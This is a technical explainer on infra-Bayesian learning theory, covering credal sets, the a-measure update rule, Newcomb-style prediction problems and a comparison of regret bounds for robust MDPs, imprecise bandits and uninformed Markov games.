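Passive prediction is easier than acting, because the learner can compare all its hypotheses on the same data. Learning theorists can then guarantee that the learner will do nearly as well as the best hypothesis in its class, even if all of them are wrong. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) deals with data whose distribution changes between training and use. It infers a set of possible distributions from several training sets and derives error bounds with and without assuming realizability.

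For such agents, one option is to add a penalty for the distance between the true environment and the nearest model:

$$\mathrm{Reg}\le C\sqrt{T}+\varepsilon T.$$

Even a small $\varepsilon$ produces a large penalty over many rounds. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the penalty over 10,000 rounds is 1,000, as much as the agent in the first two-armed example would have lost by always pulling the worse arm. Appel and Kosoy also point out that these bounds usually require the model to be accurate everywhere. If a robot's map is perfect except for one room, the error in that room determines $\varepsilon$, even if the robot has no reason to go there.

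In adversarial bandit theory, payoffs have no fixed probabilities, and an opponent chooses them afresh in every round. Regret is the gap between the agent's total payoff and that of the best single arm in hindsight. Algorithms that randomize can bring average regret to zero because the opponent can't foresee their random choices. In the bit-guessing game, either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time, so a randomizing agent also gets close to half. The construction that defeated the Bayesian therefore no longer works.

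This success doesn't extend well to environments with states. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length. Even the tractable cases need a simple description of what happens within each trial, such as a reward that is linear in the chosen action.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute instead tried to make realizability hold by using reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the oracle, and it sometimes answers at random to avoid contradictions. Two agents with access to the same oracle can each include the other among their hypotheses. Kosoy considers this solution fragile because the agents must agree in advance on the oracle and the kind of prior they use, and nothing ensures that agents built by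 different people would agree.

Appel and Kosoy's approach is closest to robust MDPs, in which each state and action leads to a set of possible distributions over the next state, and an adversary picks from the set. Most learning algorithms for robust MDPs train in a simulation and assume the real world is within a fixed distance of it. Appel and Kosoy's agent instead learns from the real world which constraints hold there, without requiring a simulation or a fixed distance.

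### Hypotheses that leave things open

An agent knows only that an urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, and that at most 25 are red. The probability of drawing red could be anything from 0 to 0.25, and the agent has no basis for choosing a number in that range. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. The credal set for the urn contains every distribution in the range. It is convex because if two distributions are possible, so is the result of tossing a coin to choose between them.

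The value of a bet is its expected reward under the least favourable distribution in the credal set $\Psi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\Psi[f]=\min_{\mu\in\Psi}\mathbb{E}_\mu[f].$$

A ticket that pays 1 for a black ball is worth 0.75, and a ticket that pays 1 for a red ball is worth 0. But together they are worth 1, because one of them is certain to win. Under ordinary probability, the separate values would add up to the joint value.

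A hypothesis, or model, $M$ assigns to each action $a$ a credal set $M(a)$, which is a set of probability distributions over observations. In Appel and Kosoy's example, a household robot can learn fairly exact probabilities for its own movements and the objects it handles, but only a range of probabilities for what people will do, especially since they may react to what the robot did earlier. A model is true if, after every history, the actual distribution is in the set assigned to the action taken. Within those sets, the environment may change from round to round or work against the agent. Several models can be true at once, just as "at most 25 balls are red" and "at most 40 balls are red" can both be true.

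If $r(a,o)$ is the reward for action $a$ and observation $o$, then

$$f^M(a)=\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mu}[r(a,o)]$$

is what the action is guaranteed to earn on average, and the maximin value of the model is the largest such guarantee, $\max_a f^M(a)$. Regret compares the agent with this value in the worst environment $\theta$ that is consistent with the model:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,M,T)=\max_{\theta\models M}\Big(T\cdot\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]\Big).$$

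If every credal set contains just one distribution, this is ordinary bandit regret. It also covers tasks with states, if an "action" is a whole policy for one episode and the "observation" is everything that happens in that episode.

Kosoy had already extended learnability in this way in 2018, when she called such hypotheses incomplete models. An incomplete model $M$ is a set of environments, and a class $H$ of them is learnable if a family of policies $\pi_\gamma$ satisfies

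$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}\Big(\max_{\pi}\min_{\mu\in M}\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U_\gamma]-\min_{\mu\in M}\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi_\gamma}[U_\gamma]\Big)=0$$

for every $M\in H$. As with ordinary learnability, the policies can't depend on which model is true. For a long-lived agent, this guarantees nearly the maximin value of any true model in the class. In the sequence of bits, "every even bit is 0" is one such model. An agent that learns it can buy the profitable tickets forever without any opinion about the odd bits.

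This considerably weakens the realizability assumption but doesn't remove it. At least one model in the class must still be true, and it must also be informative, because a model that permits everything is always true but gives a worthless guarantee.

### Updating without abandoning the plan

Credal sets have a long history in statistics and economics. Kosoy combined them with reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeatedly acts and observes. This raised the problem of how to revise a credal set when new evidence comes in.

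The obvious method, updating every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule and then planning for the worst case again, can fail, as a game based on an example that Kosoy and Appel published in 2020 shows. A host tosses a fair coin, shows it to the agent and asks the agent to say "heads" or "tails". The host uses one of two rulebooks, and the agent has no probabilities for which one. Under the first, the agent wins 1 for naming the side that is showing. Under the second, if the coin shows tails, the agent wins 0.5 whatever it says. If the coin shows heads, it wins 1 for saying "tails" and nothing for saying "heads".

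| Plan | First rulebook | Second rulebook | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side showing | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Always saying "tails" is the best plan that doesn't involve randomizing. But if the coin shows heads and the agent considers only what can still happen, either word might win 1 or nothing, so the agent becomes indifferent and may abandon its plan.

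To prevent this, the agent has to remember what its plan would have earned if the coin had shown tails. That branch contributed 0.5 to the plan's expected reward under the first rulebook and 0.25 under the second. With these amounts included, saying "tails" is worth 0.5 under the first rulebook and 0.75 under the second, while saying "heads" is worth 1 under the first and 0.25 under the second. The worst case is again 0.5 for "tails" and 0.25 for "heads", so the agent keeps to its plan.

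The general rule uses objects called a-measures. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write one as a pair $(\lambda\mu,b)$, which values a reward function $f$ at

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b.$$

Here $\mu$ is a probability distribution, $\lambda$ is a scale factor and $b$ is a constant. When the agent observes an event $L$, it keeps only the part of $\lambda\mu$ in which $L$ happened, and adds to $b$ the reward it expected from the branches where $L$ did not happen. It then rescales all the pairs together so that a guaranteed reward of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed reward of 1 is worth 1.

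Both the scaling probability and the constant are necessary. If the evidence had a probability of 0.5 under one distribution and 0.01 under another, the agent should take the first more seriously. Scaling by these probabilities alone would have the opposite effect, because the second distribution would have tiny values and nearly always be the worst case. The constant adds back the reward expected under the second distribution in the other branches.

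An infradistribution is, apart from some technical conditions, a closed convex set of a-measures. One can also describe it without probabilities, as a rule that assigns a value to every reward function. The rule must be monotonic, so that a larger reward never has a lower value, and concave, so that a mixture of two bets is worth at least the average of their separate values. For example, a half share in each of the two urn tickets pays 0.5 for certain, although the tickets' separate values average only 0.375.

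If the set has a single member, the update rule gives the same results as Bayes' rule. Otherwise, as Kosoy told Filan, the update depends on the agent's goals and on what it would have done had events gone differently, which is unusual. Kosoy's reason for an agent to care about events it knows didn't happen is that regret bounds measure performance from the starting point, so an algorithm that has to meet one should keep following the plan that looked best from there.

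### When the environment predicts the agent

The theory also applies to a family of puzzles about prediction. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box or both that box and a second one containing \$1,000. A highly reliable predictor has already put \$1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Taking both boxes yields \$1,000 more than taking only the closed box, whatever the closed box contains, yet agents who take only the closed box leave with \$1,000,000.

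Kosoy treats Newcomb's problem as a special case of nonrealizability. An agent can't contain an exact model of something that predicts it, since it could then look up the prediction and do the opposite. But it can have a hypothesis with Knightian uncertainty about what the predictor will expect. If the agent planned only for the worst case, it would take both boxes, because the closed box might be empty. Kosoy and Appel therefore add a rule that the agent receives an unlimited reward if the prediction is wrong.

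| Agent takes | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | \$1,000,000 | unlimited | \$1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | unlimited | \$1,000 | \$1,000 |

A wrong prediction can no longer be the worst case, so the agent plans as if the prediction will be right and takes one box. If the predictor never errs, no observation can contradict the added rule, even though it sounds like a cheat. Kosoy later found a more natural version in which a wrong prediction leads to an empty credal set. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the theory gives an impossible event unlimited value without the added rule.

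The update rule matters in a related puzzle, counterfactual mugging. The predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the agent can hand over \$100. If it lands tails, the agent receives \$1,000,000 only if it would have paid on heads. Being willing to pay is worth \$499,950 on average. An agent that discards the tails branch once it sees heads will refuse, while one that still counts the value of that branch will pay.

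The method fails in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the first box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both, it leaves the first box empty. The agent then never sees that box full and nothing contradicts the prediction, so an empty box is the worst case whatever the agent plans. Kosoy and Appel call the missing condition pseudocausality, which requires that results not depend on what the agent would do in a situation with zero probability.

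Adding a little randomness solves the problem. If the box is occasionally full by chance, the agent will sometimes show that the prediction was wrong, so the worst case no longer includes a wrong prediction. Kosoy said that learning algorithms often need some random exploration anyway, but found the solution "a little hacky". This part of the theory is still developing. A December 2025 post by Gelb, listed in LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* index, formalizes such problems with a "fuzzy" version of it.

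### The objection from pessimism

Planning for the worst case is useful for dealing with predictors, but it seems a poor standard for ordinary life. Suppose an agent's model says that arm B gives an average reward of 0.5 and arm A gives an average reward somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9. A guarantees only 0.4 and B guarantees 0.5, so the maximin value is 0.5. An agent that pulls B for 10,000 rounds therefore has no regret against this model, even if A's average reward is in fact 0.8 and the agent collects about 5,000 when it could have collected about 8,000.

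Appel and Kosoy reply that the agent must have low regret against every true model in its class. Suppose the class also contains a second model, in which B still pays 0.5 but A pays at least 0.8. Both models are true, so the benchmark is now 8,000. An agent that only pulls B falls 3,000 short, so a low-regret agent can no longer ignore A. In general, an agent with low regret on the whole class earns, on average, at least about the highest maximin value among the true models. It can therefore benefit from a benign world without assuming in advance that the world is benign.

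Testing A loses little reward if the second model is false. If A yields only 0.4 per trial, 300 trials lose 30 relative to the benchmark of 0.5. An opponent could also make A yield 0.8 during the trials and 0.4 afterwards. The second model would then be false and the benchmark would return to 0.5, but the agent would have gained 90 over that benchmark during the trials. That would offset its losses for 900 rounds while it noticed the change.

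This answers the objection only to the extent that the class contains the right models. Without the second model, the agent has no reason to try A. The agent that Aryal and colleagues built ignores a better arm when it has a single model of this kind. They defend this as correct because the good results might be bait. The class could include a model for each possible minimum payment, but a larger class usually takes longer to learn.

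Patterns over time are a harder test. Suppose A yields 0.9 in odd-numbered rounds and 0.4 in even-numbered ones. The second model is false, and the first guarantees only 0.5. Always pulling A would average 0.65, and alternating between the arms would average 0.7. An adversarial bandit algorithm has the stronger guarantee here because it approaches the 0.65 of the best single arm. An infra-Bayesian agent can exceed both guarantees, but only if someone has included a model of the alternating pattern in its class. For simple bandits, maximin regret is a weaker standard than hindsight regret, but it remains achievable in environments with states, where hindsight regret may not be.

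Another version of the objection is that the worst case is always a catastrophe. A person might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but nobody should plan every action around that possibility. Kosoy replies that an infra-Bayesian agent uses a prior to average across its hypotheses and takes the worst case only within each one. One hypothesis might put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and the agent could learn that the limit holds.

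Hopeless hypotheses also have no effect on the agent's choices when it assigns them probabilities. Suppose it assigns 95% probability to an ordinary bandit and 5% to a hypothesis in which a meteor may destroy everything whatever the agent does. Under the second hypothesis, every action has value zero, so the agent multiplies all the ordinary values by 0.95 and their order doesn't change. If it had Knightian uncertainty between the two hypotheses instead, it would plan only for the meteor. The agent's choices therefore depend heavily on where the designer uses probabilities and where they leave a range.

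A hypothesis that predicts punishment for only certain actions changes how the agent ranks its actions. If that hypothesis has enough prior weight, an infra-Bayesian agent avoids those actions, as AIXI would, and may never learn that they were safe. Kosoy regards infra-Bayesianism as largely separate from the problem of traps. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent addresses that problem under the assumption of realizability.

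The alignment researcher Rohin Shah has asked why theorists shouldn't use the best case instead of the worst case. Kosoy uses the worst case because only it gives a guarantee. If a true model has a maximin value of 0.5, the agent can secure 0.5 in every environment the model permits, whereas a best-case value of 0.9 implies only that the agent could get 0.9 in at least one of those environments. This is a good reason for a theory meant to prove guarantees, but it doesn't show that an agent should always prefer a small certain gain to a large probable one.

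It remains uncertain whether a model can be simple enough to compute and still informative enough to act on. Kosoy has suggested starting with detailed hypotheses that require too much computation to use and replacing each with a coarser one that the agent can compute. The right level of detail can be hard to choose. If a self-driving car's model allows oncoming drivers to swerve at any moment, the worst case on every two-lane road is a head-on collision, so a car that plans for the worst case should stay parked. To drive at all, it needs a model that limits how often people swerve, and that limit has to hold for the drivers it actually meets.

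## The regret bounds proved for infra-Bayesian agents

An agent with a good class of models still has to learn which of them are true. Regret bounds limit how much reward it can lose while learning. Since 2020, theorists have proved several that compare an agent's reward with a maximin value. All of them let part of the environment behave arbitrarily. They differ in what the agent can observe, how many states and actions it can handle, and whether the algorithm could run in a practical amount of time.

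### Games against an unseen opponent

*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang et al., 2020) studies a learner that plays $T$ episodes of a game, each $H$ steps long. At every step, the learner and an opponent choose actions simultaneously. Their joint choice determines a reward between 0 and 1 and the probabilities of the next state. The learner sees the reward and the next state but never the opponent's action. It therefore can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the opponent, so it can't work out the rules however long it plays.

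They first showed that a learner can't always match the usual benchmark, the best fixed policy in hindsight, in a practical number of episodes. Their example resembles a combination lock. In each episode, the learner makes $H$ binary choices and earns the high reward at the end only if all of them match a secret code. The opponent randomly relabels the states in every episode, so the learner can't tell from the states whether its choices so far were right. After $T$ episodes, any algorithm's regret is at least about $\min(\sqrt{2^H T},\,T)$. With 30 steps, the learner needs on the order of a billion episodes before its average regret begins to fall.

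Tian and colleagues therefore compared the learner's reward with the minimax value of the game, which is the most the learner could guarantee against any opponent if it knew the rules. Their algorithm, V-OL, treats each state as a small adversarial bandit. It keeps an optimistic estimate of the future reward from each state and gives higher probability to actions that have recently done well there. Because the algorithm never estimates what each of the opponent's actions does, the regret bound doesn't depend on how many actions the opponent has. The same bound holds for ten opponents, since they can be treated as one opponent that chooses their joint actions.

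An opponent that changes its behaviour makes old estimates wrong, so V-OL gives extra weight to recent episodes. A parameter $G$ controls how much. Leaving out logarithms and a small constant term, the regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{G H^5 S A T}+\frac{HT}{G},$$

where $S$ is the largest number of states at any step and $A$ is the number of actions. A larger $G$ makes the algorithm forget faster. This reduces the error from outdated estimates, which is the second term, but leaves less data behind each decision and so increases the first. The best choice of $G$ makes the terms equal and gives

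$$H^2 (SA)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

This form of the bound holds when $T \geq H^3SA$. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, that threshold is 40,000 episodes, which is also when the bound first drops below the total reward available. The algorithm is fast and needs little memory.

### Bandits that leave part of the outcome open

Imprecise bandits, which Kosoy introduced in a May 2024 preprint, have no states but allow infinitely many arms. The main example in the version published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in July 2025 is a city's traffic lights. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another to the cinema, and a third crosses both. Each day the agent sets the lights at the two crossings and then sees how many trips people made on each road. Its reward is minus the total waiting time.

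The agent assumes that the average number of trips on the crossing road doesn't change, and that the average number of leisure trips doesn't either. Residents can divide their leisure trips between the beach and the cinema however they like, perhaps because of the weather, the films or the lights themselves. A hypothesis $\theta$ therefore permits every distribution of trips $y$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}[y_{\text{cross}}]=\theta_1,\qquad \mathbb{E}[y_{\text{beach}}+y_{\text{cinema}}]=\theta_2.$$

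Suppose each light has an 80-second cycle. A driver who faces $r$ seconds of red per cycle has an $r/80$ chance of stopping and then waits $r/2$ seconds on average, for an expected wait of $r^2/160$ seconds. With 20 seconds of red for beach drivers and 60 for cinema drivers, the expected waits are 2.5 and 22.5 seconds. With 40 seconds of red for each, both expected waits are 10 seconds. The unequal setting might be better on a day when everyone goes to the beach, but the hypothesis also permits a day when everyone goes to the cinema. The equal setting has the better guarantee, and regret compares the agent with the best guarantee available. To find the setting with the best guarantee, the agent has to learn how heavy the two kinds of traffic are.

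Ordinary bandit theory doesn't apply here, because the residents' choices don't follow a fixed distribution. Adversarial bandit theory doesn't apply either, because there are infinitely many settings of the lights and results from one setting may not carry over to a similar one. Drivers may change their habits abruptly when some duration crosses a threshold.

Kosoy's algorithm, imprecise UCB, keeps a set of hypotheses that are still plausible. It picks the one with the highest maximin value and repeatedly plays that hypothesis's best arm. If the average outcome fits the hypothesis, the agent is earning about that value. If it doesn't, the agent eventually has enough evidence to remove a large part of the plausible set. The number of such cuts is limited because each one shrinks the set's volume by a constant factor.

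The resulting regret is at most of order

$$\frac{R}{\text{sine}}\;D_Z^{2}\,D_W^{5/6}\,\sqrt{T},$$

again without logarithms and a term that doesn't grow with $T$. Here $D_Z$ is the dimension of the space of hypotheses and $D_W$ is the dimension of the space of linear conditions that each one imposes on the expected outcome.

The parameters $R$ and sine have no counterpart in the classical theory. $R$ resembles the condition number of a matrix, and can be large when a change in a hypothesis's parameters strongly affects its predictions in some directions and hardly affects them in others. The sine measures the angle at which a hypothesis's conditions cut through the set of possible outcomes. Suppose the outcomes fill a disc of radius 1 and the hypothesis restricts the average outcome to a straight line. If the line passes 0.6 from the centre, the sine is at least 0.8. At a distance of 0.999,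 the line is almost a tangent and the lower bound on the sine falls to about 0.045. The part of that line inside the disc extends about 0.045 to each side of its midpoint, and moving the line outwards by 0.001 shrinks it to a point, so an error in locating the line can cause an error about 45 times as large in the worst outcome. In her master's thesis, Kosoy gave examples where no power-law bound is possible without these parameters.

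A medical example from the paper illustrates the size of the constants. Each month a doctor prescribes doses of several drugs to a patient with three symptoms, one of which is too complicated to predict. Kosoy calculates a sine of 1, $R\le 12$, $D_Z=10$ and $D_W=5$, so the factor in front of $\sqrt{T}$ is about 4,600. Even without the hidden constants and logarithms, the bound on average regret drops below 1 only after 21 million months, or 1.75 million years.

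The theorem requires each hypothesis to consist of equations. Kosoy remarks that simple examples where each hypothesis is an inequality on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds, though she doesn't give the argument. The following example shows one way this can happen. Suppose the arms are all directions in 100-dimensional space, and the true hypothesis is that each arm $x$ gives a reward of at least $\theta\cdot x$ for some unknown direction $\theta$. The best arm is $\theta$ itself, which gives a reward of 1. The environment gives a reward of exactly 0.5 for every arm more than 60 degrees from $\theta$, which satisfies the hypothesis. Fewer than one direction in ten million is closer than that, so the agent almost always sees 0.5 and learns almost nothing about where $\theta$ is. If the hypothesis were instead that each arm's reward is exactly $\theta\cdot x$ on average, 100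 well-chosen arms would be enough to locate $\theta$.

This restriction is awkward for a theory of partial knowledge, since "at least this much" is a natural thing to know. It matters mainly when there are many arms. When there are only a few, the agent can use an adversarial bandit algorithm and doesn't need the hypotheses.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

Appel and Kosoy proved more general bounds in June 2025. They adapted the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had introduced for ordinary models. The coefficient measures how much reward an agent might have to give up each round while it is still telling the models apart.

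The definition needs a measure of how well a model fits the agent's current belief. For probability distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$, the squared Hellinger distance is

$$D_H^2(\mu,\nu)=\tfrac12\sum_o\big(\sqrt{\mu(o)}-\sqrt{\nu(o)}\big)^2,$$

which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never produce the same observation. For credal sets, Appel and Kosoy use a one-way distance,

$$D_H(\Psi\to\Phi)=\max_{\mu\in\Psi}\min_{\nu\in\Phi}D_H(\mu,\nu).$$

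The distance from "exactly 20 of the 100 balls are red" to "at most 25 are red" is zero, because the looser model allows the exact belief. The distance in the other direction is positive.

Now let $\overline M$ be the agent's belief and $\mathcal H$ its hypothesis class ($H$ is still the episode length). As before, $f^M(a)$ is what action $a$ guarantees under model $M$. The coefficient is

$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H,\overline M)=\min_{p}\,\max_{\mu}\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[\max f^M-f^{\overline M}(a)\big]\;:\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_H^2(\overline M(a)\to M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}.$$

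The agent chooses $p$, the probabilities of its actions. An adversary then spreads a total weight $\mu$ of at most 1 over the models. It looks for models whose promised reward is higher than the agent expects to earn, but which predict nearly the same observations for the actions the agent is likely to take. The coefficient is small if the agent can always choose actions that either earn close to the promised reward or produce observations that would reveal the difference. The coefficient's value under the least favourable belief, written $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)$, depends only on the class.

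For example, suppose an agent believes that each arm of a bandit pays one coin with probability 0.5. In one rival model the left arm pays with probability 0.6, and in another the right arm does. The squared distance between the payoff distributions of a 50% arm and a 60% arm is about 0.005. If the agent pulls each arm half the time, its average squared distance from either rival is 0.0025. With $\varepsilon^2=0.001$, the adversary can give the rivals a total weight of only 0.4. The better arm in each rival pays 0.1 more on average than the agent expects, so the coefficient is 0.04. A rival with a smaller gap would be harder to detect, but its better arm would also pay less. If the class contains rivals with every possible gap, the worst has a gap of about $2\varepsilon$, and the coefficient is also about $2\varepsilon$.

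The algorithm, Estimations to Decisions, repeats the same steps on every round:

1. An estimator turns the history so far into a belief.
2. The algorithm computes the action probabilities that minimize the coefficient for this belief, and draws an action from them.
3. It observes the result, and sets aside any model whose accumulated distance from the estimator's beliefs has exceeded a limit $\beta$.

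With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimator keeps the total distance between its beliefs and any true model below $\beta$, and overestimates the agent's total reward by at most $\alpha$. The theorem then states that

$$\mathrm{Reg}\le 2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

If the coefficient is proportional to $\varepsilon$, as in the bandit example, and $\beta$ grows only logarithmically, regret grows roughly like $\sqrt T$.

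### An estimator run as a prediction market

The estimator works like a betting market, an idea Appel and Kosoy took partly from logical induction. Each of $N$ models has its own bettor, who starts with $1/(2N)$ of the total wealth. For every action, the estimator sets odds on the possible observations, and each bettor bets against the odds if they conflict with its model. The estimator chooses the odds so that the total wealth stays the same whatever happens.

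If the odds kept disagreeing with a true model, that model's bettor would keep making money. But no bettor can own more than the whole market, so its wealth can grow by a factor of at most $2N$. This limits the total squared distance between the odds and the true model to $\ln(2N/\delta)$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a million models and $\delta=0.01$, the limit is about 19 however long the agent runs, and having a million times as many models would raise it by only about 14.

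An estimator can be accurate in this sense and still overestimate rewards. Suppose a true model guarantees that an arm pays at least 0.7, and the arm actually pays 0.8. An estimator that keeps predicting 0.9 is consistent with the model, but the agent will keep choosing the arm because it expects 0.9. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which starts with almost half the wealth and always bets that rewards will be lower than the odds imply. An estimator that overestimated rewards would lose money to this bettor, so the total overestimate can grow no faster than $\sqrt T$.

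### Which classes are learnable

Appel and Kosoy use these results to characterize the classes that are learnable in their strict sense, with regret bounded by a sublinear power of $T$. A class is learnable if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of $\varepsilon$ and an estimator exists whose total errors grow more slowly than some power of $T$ with exponent below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of $\varepsilon$, as $1/\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ does, no algorithm can learn the class in this sense.

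The characterization separates learnable classes from unlearnable ones but gives only a rough idea of the best rate. Appel and Kosoy compare their upper and lower bounds in three cases, ignoring the cost of estimation:

| Coefficient shrinks like | Regret at most | Regret at least | Range for a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | $T^{1/2}$ | theorem doesn't apply | up to 1,000 |
| $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{1/2}$ | 1,000 to 32,000 |
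| $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ | $T^{5/6}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | 32,000 to 100,000 |

Foster and colleagues' bounds for ordinary models are much closer together. The gap matters least where the coefficient is proportional to $\varepsilon$, because many robust classes contain ordinary bandits, for which $\sqrt T$ is the best possible rate.

For the linear bandits that Kosoy studied, the new method replaces $D_Z^2$ with $D_Z$, which matches the classical theory. In the medical example, the factor in front of $\sqrt T$ falls from about 4,600 to about 270, but the bound would still become informative only after 6,000 years of monthly appointments.

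### Comparing the bounds for robust MDPs

Appel and Kosoy also apply the method to robust MDPs with a fixed episode length, where choosing a policy for an episode counts as one action. The class of robust MDPs is too large to give every model its own bettor, so they replace each model with a simpler surrogate, which has one recommended action for each state and step. Its only requirement is that after this action, the reward plus a score for the next state is at least a certain amount on average. If the original model is true, then so is its surrogate, and low regret against the surrogate implies low regret against the original. These surrogates are inequalities, but with finitely many states and actions they don't lead to the endless search in the 100-dimensional example.

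The coefficient is at most about $\sqrt{HSA}\,\varepsilon$, and the estimator's total error is about $HS^2$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret bound is

$$T\times\sqrt{HSA}\times\sqrt{\frac{HS^2}{T}}=H\sqrt{S^3AT}.$$

This assumes that the model permits at least one environment in which the expected total reward from any point in an episode never exceeds 1. A robust MDP can also count as one of Tian and colleagues' games, if the opponent commits in advance to a response to every action the learner might take. Their bound doesn't depend on how many options this gives the opponent, so the two results can compete on the same problem. Comparing the formulas as stated,

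$$H\sqrt{S^3AT}<H^2(SA)^{1/3}T^{2/3}\quad\text{when}\quad T>\frac{S^7A}{H^6}.$$

For 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, the new bound is better after 40 episodes, but neither bound is informative at that point. Both formulas give a regret of 4,000, while the total reward can't exceed 400 on Tian and colleagues' scale or 40 on Appel and Kosoy's.

The scales also differ, because rewards in Tian and colleagues' games can add up to $H$ per episode. If both bounds assume a total reward of at most 1, the older one loses a factor of $H$ and the crossover moves to $T=S^7A$, or 40 million episodes. The table gives average regret per episode on this common scale, where any value of 1 or more is uninformative:

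| Episodes | Tian and colleagues | Appel and Kosoy |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 1.00 | 3.16 |
| 400,000 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 40 million | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 billion | 0.022 | 0.010 |

The older bound is better for any run of realistic length, and its advantage grows quickly with the number of states. With a million states, the newer bound becomes better only after about $4\times10^{42}$ episodes. Appel and Kosoy's rate is a theoretical advance because it shows that uncertainty of this kind needn't make regret grow faster than the classical $\sqrt T$ rate. A designer with a few million episodes would still choose V-OL, which also runs much faster.

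### Simultaneous moves

Appel and Kosoy describe the earlier work on games as a special case of their framework, but the benchmarks differ when players move at the same time. Liu, Luo and colleagues pointed out in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (February 2026) that Appel and Kosoy's adversary can respond to the agent's current action.

Suppose the agent and its opponent each show heads or tails, and the agent wins 1 if they match. If neither sees the other's choice, the agent can guarantee an average of 0.5 by tossing a coin. If the opponent sees the agent's choice first, the agent can guarantee only 0. An agent that loses every round therefore has no regret by Appel and Kosoy's standard, but a regret of 0.5 per round by Tian and colleagues' standard. So the $\sqrt T$ result for robust MDPs left open whether the same rate was possible in simultaneous games.

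The February paper sharpened the benchmark further. It compares the learner with what it could have guaranteed against only those policies that the opponent actually used. If the opponent never changes its policy, this becomes ordinary regret. The paper's algorithm adapts to how much the opponent changes, and if the opponent switches policy $L$ times, regret is at most about $\sqrt{LT}$. With four switches in a million episodes that is 2,000, compared with 10,000 for $T^{2/3}$, again ignoring the other factors. (Appel and Kosoy's bound also improves when the opponent never changes, because an ordinary MDP is then among the true models.)

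An opponent that changed often could still force the slower rate. In November, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) explained in *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* why this method does no better. Suppose some state gives the learner zero loss for the first 990,000 of a million episodes and a loss of 1 per visit for the last 10,000. A running average of the state's loss never rises above 0.01, so over the last 10,000 episodes the estimates passed back to earlier decisions add up to at most 100, while the real loss is 10,000. Forgetting old episodes faster would reduce this lag, but the learner would have to relearn its decisions from less data. The best compromise gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

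Their new algorithm avoids the running average. It keeps a large collection of tables that each predict the future loss from every state, and shifts weight towards tables whose predictions at successive steps agree with what it observes. It mixes the tables' policies in proportions that can vary from state to state, chosen to keep the loss estimates close to the loss of the policy it follows. The regret is at most about $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AT}$, where $S$ now counts the states across all steps. This is the first worst-case $\sqrt T$ bound for simultaneous games with hidden actions.

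In the running example, $S$ is now 100, and the bound happens to give the same averages as Appel and Kosoy's column in the table. But for a million episodes, the collection could contain about $10^{700}$ tables. The paper leaves open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve the same rate.

### Predicting what could happen

Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studied partial hypotheses in a simpler setting without rewards or probabilities. On each round the learner sees an instance $x$ and predicts a set $\alpha$ of possible labels, and then the true label $y$ appears. The true hypothesis $h^*$ also gives a set of labels for each instance. The prediction is correct if

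$$y\in\alpha\subseteq h^*(x).$$

A prediction is overconfident if it leaves out the true label, and underconfident if it includes a label that the true hypothesis rules out. For example, a program that compresses Python files can learn that a line beginning "2=" must continue with another "=", while many symbols can follow "2==".

Kosoy proved that with finitely many labels, every hypothesis class falls into one of three groups, according to whether the best learner's worst-case number of mistakes over $N$ rounds stays below a constant, grows like $\sqrt N$ up to logarithmic factors, or equals $N$. In classical online learning, where each hypothesis gives a single label, there is no $\sqrt N$ group.

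An example with an endless row of lamps shows how such a bound arises. Exactly one lamp is stuck on, and any other may be on or off whenever the learner is asked about it. The correct prediction for the stuck lamp is "on", and the safe prediction for the others is "on or off". A learner that always predicts "on or off" is wrong every time it meets the stuck lamp, and never finds out. Suppose instead that the learner has 10,000 rounds and switches to "on" for any lamp it has seen on 100 times and never off. It makes at most 100 cautious mistakes about the stuck lamp. If another lamp turns off after the switch, the learner makes one overconfident mistake. Each such mistake requires having already seen that lamp 100 times, so fewer than 100 of them fit into 10,000 rounds. The learner therefore makes fewer than 200 mistakes in total.

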